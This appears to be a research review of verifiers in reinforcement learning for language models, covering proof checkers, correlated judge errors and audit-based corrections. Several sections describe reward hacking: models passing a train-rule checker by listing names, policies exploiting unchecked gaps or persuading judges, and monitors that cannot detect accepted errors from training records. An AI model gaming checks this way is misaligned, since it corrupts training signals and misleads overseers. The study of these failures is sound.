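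As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. The developers generated many assessments of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the reported faults. They gave a proof a low label if enough confirmed assessments supported that label, and a 1 if no assessment found a genuine fault. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts but give no figures. If every assessment missed a proof's faults, the proof would have entered the training data labelled as correct.

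The final results include outside evidence because mathematicians graded the proofs. For each problem, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. These are strong results for a trained judge, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed and how much came from the extensive search.

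Rewarding only the verdict can also destabilise the verifier's training. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers with 8 to 32 billion parameters to judge proofs as correct or incorrect. A random verdict is right about half the time, so the reward also reinforced repetitive or malformed assessments. Training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps of the first visible signs. The researchers prevented this partly by using another language model to withhold the reward from such text. This filter checks only whether the assessment is fluent, so a fluent assessment that invents a fault would still pass.

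### Eight checks instead of one

Checking a proof several times and accepting it only if every check passes should catch more flaws, but it should also reject more valid proofs. Suppose each check misses a flaw 60% of the time and wrongly rejects a valid proof 3% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, eight checks all miss the flaw with probability

$$0.6^8 \approx 1.7\%$$

and at least one rejects a valid proof with probability

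$$1 - 0.97^8 \approx 22\%$$

These error rates are realistic. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 888 expert-marked proofs of university-level theorems. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs and rejected 3.6% of the valid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 27% of the invalid proofs but rejected 21% of the valid ones, almost always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. The researchers selected proofs on which another verifier had given inconsistent verdicts, so error rates on ordinary proofs may be lower.

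Correct verdicts often had poor explanations. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with reasons that matched the experts' well enough, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons.

For their own grading, Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight of the verifier's checks. The table compares the results on 94 held-out proofs with those expected if the eight checks were independent.

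| Error | One check | Eight checks, if independent | Eight checks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs accepted | 23.0% | under 0.001% | 15.0% |
| Valid proofs rejected | 18.6% | 81% | 20.6% |

The eight checks mostly made the same mistakes. They caught about as many flaws as 1.3 independent checks would have, and rejected about as many valid proofs as 1.1 would have. The strict rule therefore helped far less than it would have if the checks had been independent, but it was still worthwhile, since it caught another 8% of the invalid proofs and lost only 2% of the valid ones.

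The remaining errors matter most when valid proofs are rare. If half the candidates are valid, 84% of those that pass all eight checks will be valid. If only a tenth are valid, the figure drops to 37%. Adding more checks can't fix this if all of them miss some of the same flaws. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) studies this limit in theory. It also cites a test of 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors but could catch the same errors when they came from outside the model. This is a concern for DeepSeekMath-V2, which used a single model to write and check proofs in its final search.

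Using different models might help if their mistakes differed enough. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent mistakes would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Unanimous verdicts on proofs are not fully reliable either. Yang and colleagues kept only proofs on which five judgments from three models agreed, then had people check samples from 30 groups of these proofs. In 12 groups, the unanimous verdicts did not match the human ones often enough to pass.

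### Labels from machine-checked proofs

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its formal language. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used it to label the steps of proofs in ordinary English. A Claude model receives a theorem and writes each step of a proof both as a sentence and as Lean code, without seeing whether Lean accepts the code. Lean then checks the code in order. Sentences whose code comes before the first failure are labelled correct, and the rest incorrect. The verifier trained on these labels reads only the sentences.

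The translation can fail even when the mathematics is sound, for example if the code applies a rule in the wrong direction or relies on automation that fails. A second language model sorted the failures into formal and mathematical ones, and the researchers discarded the proofs with formal failures. In a blind audit, Claude Opus 5 judged 77% to 93% of the failing steps in the discarded categories to be sound. It also judged 13 of 30 to be sound in each of the two largest remaining categories. If the audit is right, more than 40% of the supposed first errors in those two categories are not errors.

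Lean can also accept code that doesn't capture the problem. It would accept $3 \times 5 = 15$ as a translation of the claim that Jeff walks 15 miles a week, because the arithmetic is correct even though it leaves out the walk home. LeanPRM relies on the second language model to catch mismatches between sentences and code, so the labels still depend partly on a language model's judgment. One training proof labelled correct contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

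The final dataset has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 step labels, none of them from human annotators. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of 200 held-out proofs before training on this dataset and in 74.7% after. The same model trained instead on the human labels of PRM800K reached 60.3%. The LeanPRM verifier also did better on three of four outside benchmarks.

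LeanPRM did worse on ProcessBench, at 74.9 compared with 83.0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect this is because LeanPRM treats any unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. The benefit for selection was small. When the verifier chose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. The researchers left training a policy against LeanPRM for future work.

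The 200 held-out proofs also test whether models make independent mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) each mislabelled between 20% and 28% of them. All four mislabelled the same 26 proofs, whereas the expected number would be about 0.6 if their mistakes were independent.

That comparison probably exaggerates the models' shared blind spots. Some proofs are harder than others, and three of the four models come from one company. The models could also fail on the same proof in different ways. On one proof, two models marked every step correct and the other two flagged the error one step too late. Given the audit results, some of the 26 labels may also be wrong. But even if faulty labels explained 20 of the 26 cases, the remaining six would be ten times the number expected if the models made mistakes independently.

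### When a rule accepts the wrong kind of answer

Rule-based checks make no errors of judgment, but a policy can still exploit what they leave unchecked. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains travelling east or west and asked for a general rule that explained the direction, such as that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. The checker accepted these lists because they gave every train the right direction.

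To detect this shortcut, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and tested the model's answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. Among 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 used the shortcut four times, GPT-5 mini at high reasoning 83 times, and GPT-5 nano 368 times. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule for only 3% but passed the original check with a shortcut on another 74%.

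Models trained without verifiable rewards never used the shortcut, but neither did two of the three Olmo models trained with them, so such training does not always lead to it. Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence of cause in a controlled experiment, training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with the original check and one with the renaming check. With the original check, a gap between the two measures opened around step 250 and reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

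The improved check works because the researchers knew that names should not matter. It leaves the trains' attributes unchanged, so an answer listing every eastbound train's exact combination of colours and loads could still pass. Blocking that shortcut would require another test, such as applying the rule to new trains.

Ordinary answer checkers also make correlated errors across answers to the same question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that eight answers to one question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent answers. The correlation was near zero for simple formatting, such as units, but much higher for answers containing fractions, roots or intervals. If a checker wrongly rejects all eight answers in a group, GRPO gets no training signal from that question.

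### When accepted errors take over

Rewards can rise while accuracy falls, even if the checker never rejects a correct answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *VERIFIER ERRORS IN RLVR*, explain this using the share of answers that the checker accepts, $p$, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong, $q$. The share of all answers that are correct is then $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 60% to 70% while $q$ rises from 20% to 35%, accuracy falls from 48% to 45.5%.

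With dots for rates of change, correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the loss from accepted answers becoming worse, and the right side is the gain from more answers being accepted.

Whether $q$ grows depends on how an update affects correct answers ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected answers ($N$). Let $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ be the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make each group more likely as quickly as possible. Under idealised training that follows the exact gradient of the reward, $q$ grows when

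$$(v_H-v_G)\cdot(v_G-v_N) + q\,\|v_H-v_G\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second is never negative and grows with $q$, because common errors contribute more to each update. In the simplest case, with one answer of each kind and a separate parameter for each, the condition holds if the accepted error is already more likely than the correct answer. In a language model, the answers share parameters, which can help or hinder accepted errors.

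In simulations with a small policy, the trend in correctness depended on how many accepted answers were wrong at the start. With 10% wrong, correctness rose throughout the recorded run. With 30% wrong, it rose and then fell, and with 50% wrong, it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor can't, in general, detect accepted errors from a training record containing only answers, the checker's rewards and the policy's updates. Two tasks can have the same checker even if every accepted answer is correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. The policy receives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same record, and no monitor can tell the tasks apart from that record alone. Knowledge about the task can make it possible to distinguish them, as in the renaming test.

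Audits can also break it, because an auditor determines whether an accepted answer is really correct. The proposed correction uses the audited errors to change the policy's update by

$$u = -\lambda\,P_\perp \nabla p_{H_A}$$

Here $p_{H_A}$ is the probability of the audited errors and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting the gradient $\nabla p_{H_A}$ makes these errors less likely. The projection $P_\perp$ removes any part of the correction that would alter how quickly acceptance grows. If the correction slows the growth of accepted errors, it must therefore speed up the growth of correct answers by the same amount. For both audited and unaudited errors to decline, the correction must be strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the reward, and the two kinds of error must be similar enough.

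The experiment trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace digits according to a rule. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with those two correct and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when auditors checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

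This recovery is impressive, but the setting was easy for audits. The planted error was common and took the same form in every question, so a quarter of the answers provided plenty of examples. The audits were also accurate, and the checker stayed the same. Rare or varied errors would require many more audits. In PURE, known answers for a tenth of the problems similarly kept the policy from learning to give empty replies.

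### Reasoning that nothing outside the judge can check

No answer key, test or formal version exists for many arguments, such as an interpretation of a historical source or a case for funding one research project over another. Parts of them can still be checked. A program can repeat a calculation, and a person can compare a quotation with its source. But a policy rewarded for passing these checks may fill its arguments with easily verified claims and neglect the inference that connects them.

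Human audits can cover that inference, but they detect common faults much better than rare ones. If experts check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. A fault present in one answer in 1,000 would have a 74% chance of being absent from the sample, and further training could make it common. The estimate also applies only to the policy that wrote those answers, so developers would have to repeat the audit as training continues.

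For open-ended arguments, experts may disagree about what counts as an error, or find a fluent but weak argument convincing. If their verdicts become part of the reward, the policy can learn to persuade them, just as it can learn to persuade a language model. Later events sometimes settle the matter, as when a forecast proves wrong or an experiment fails, but this evidence often arrives too late for training.

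Without proof checking or other outside evidence, the main safeguard is to limit how hard the policy optimises the score, as DeepSeek did with its preference rewards. Choosing a safe limit for a new task still requires some independent measure of quality.
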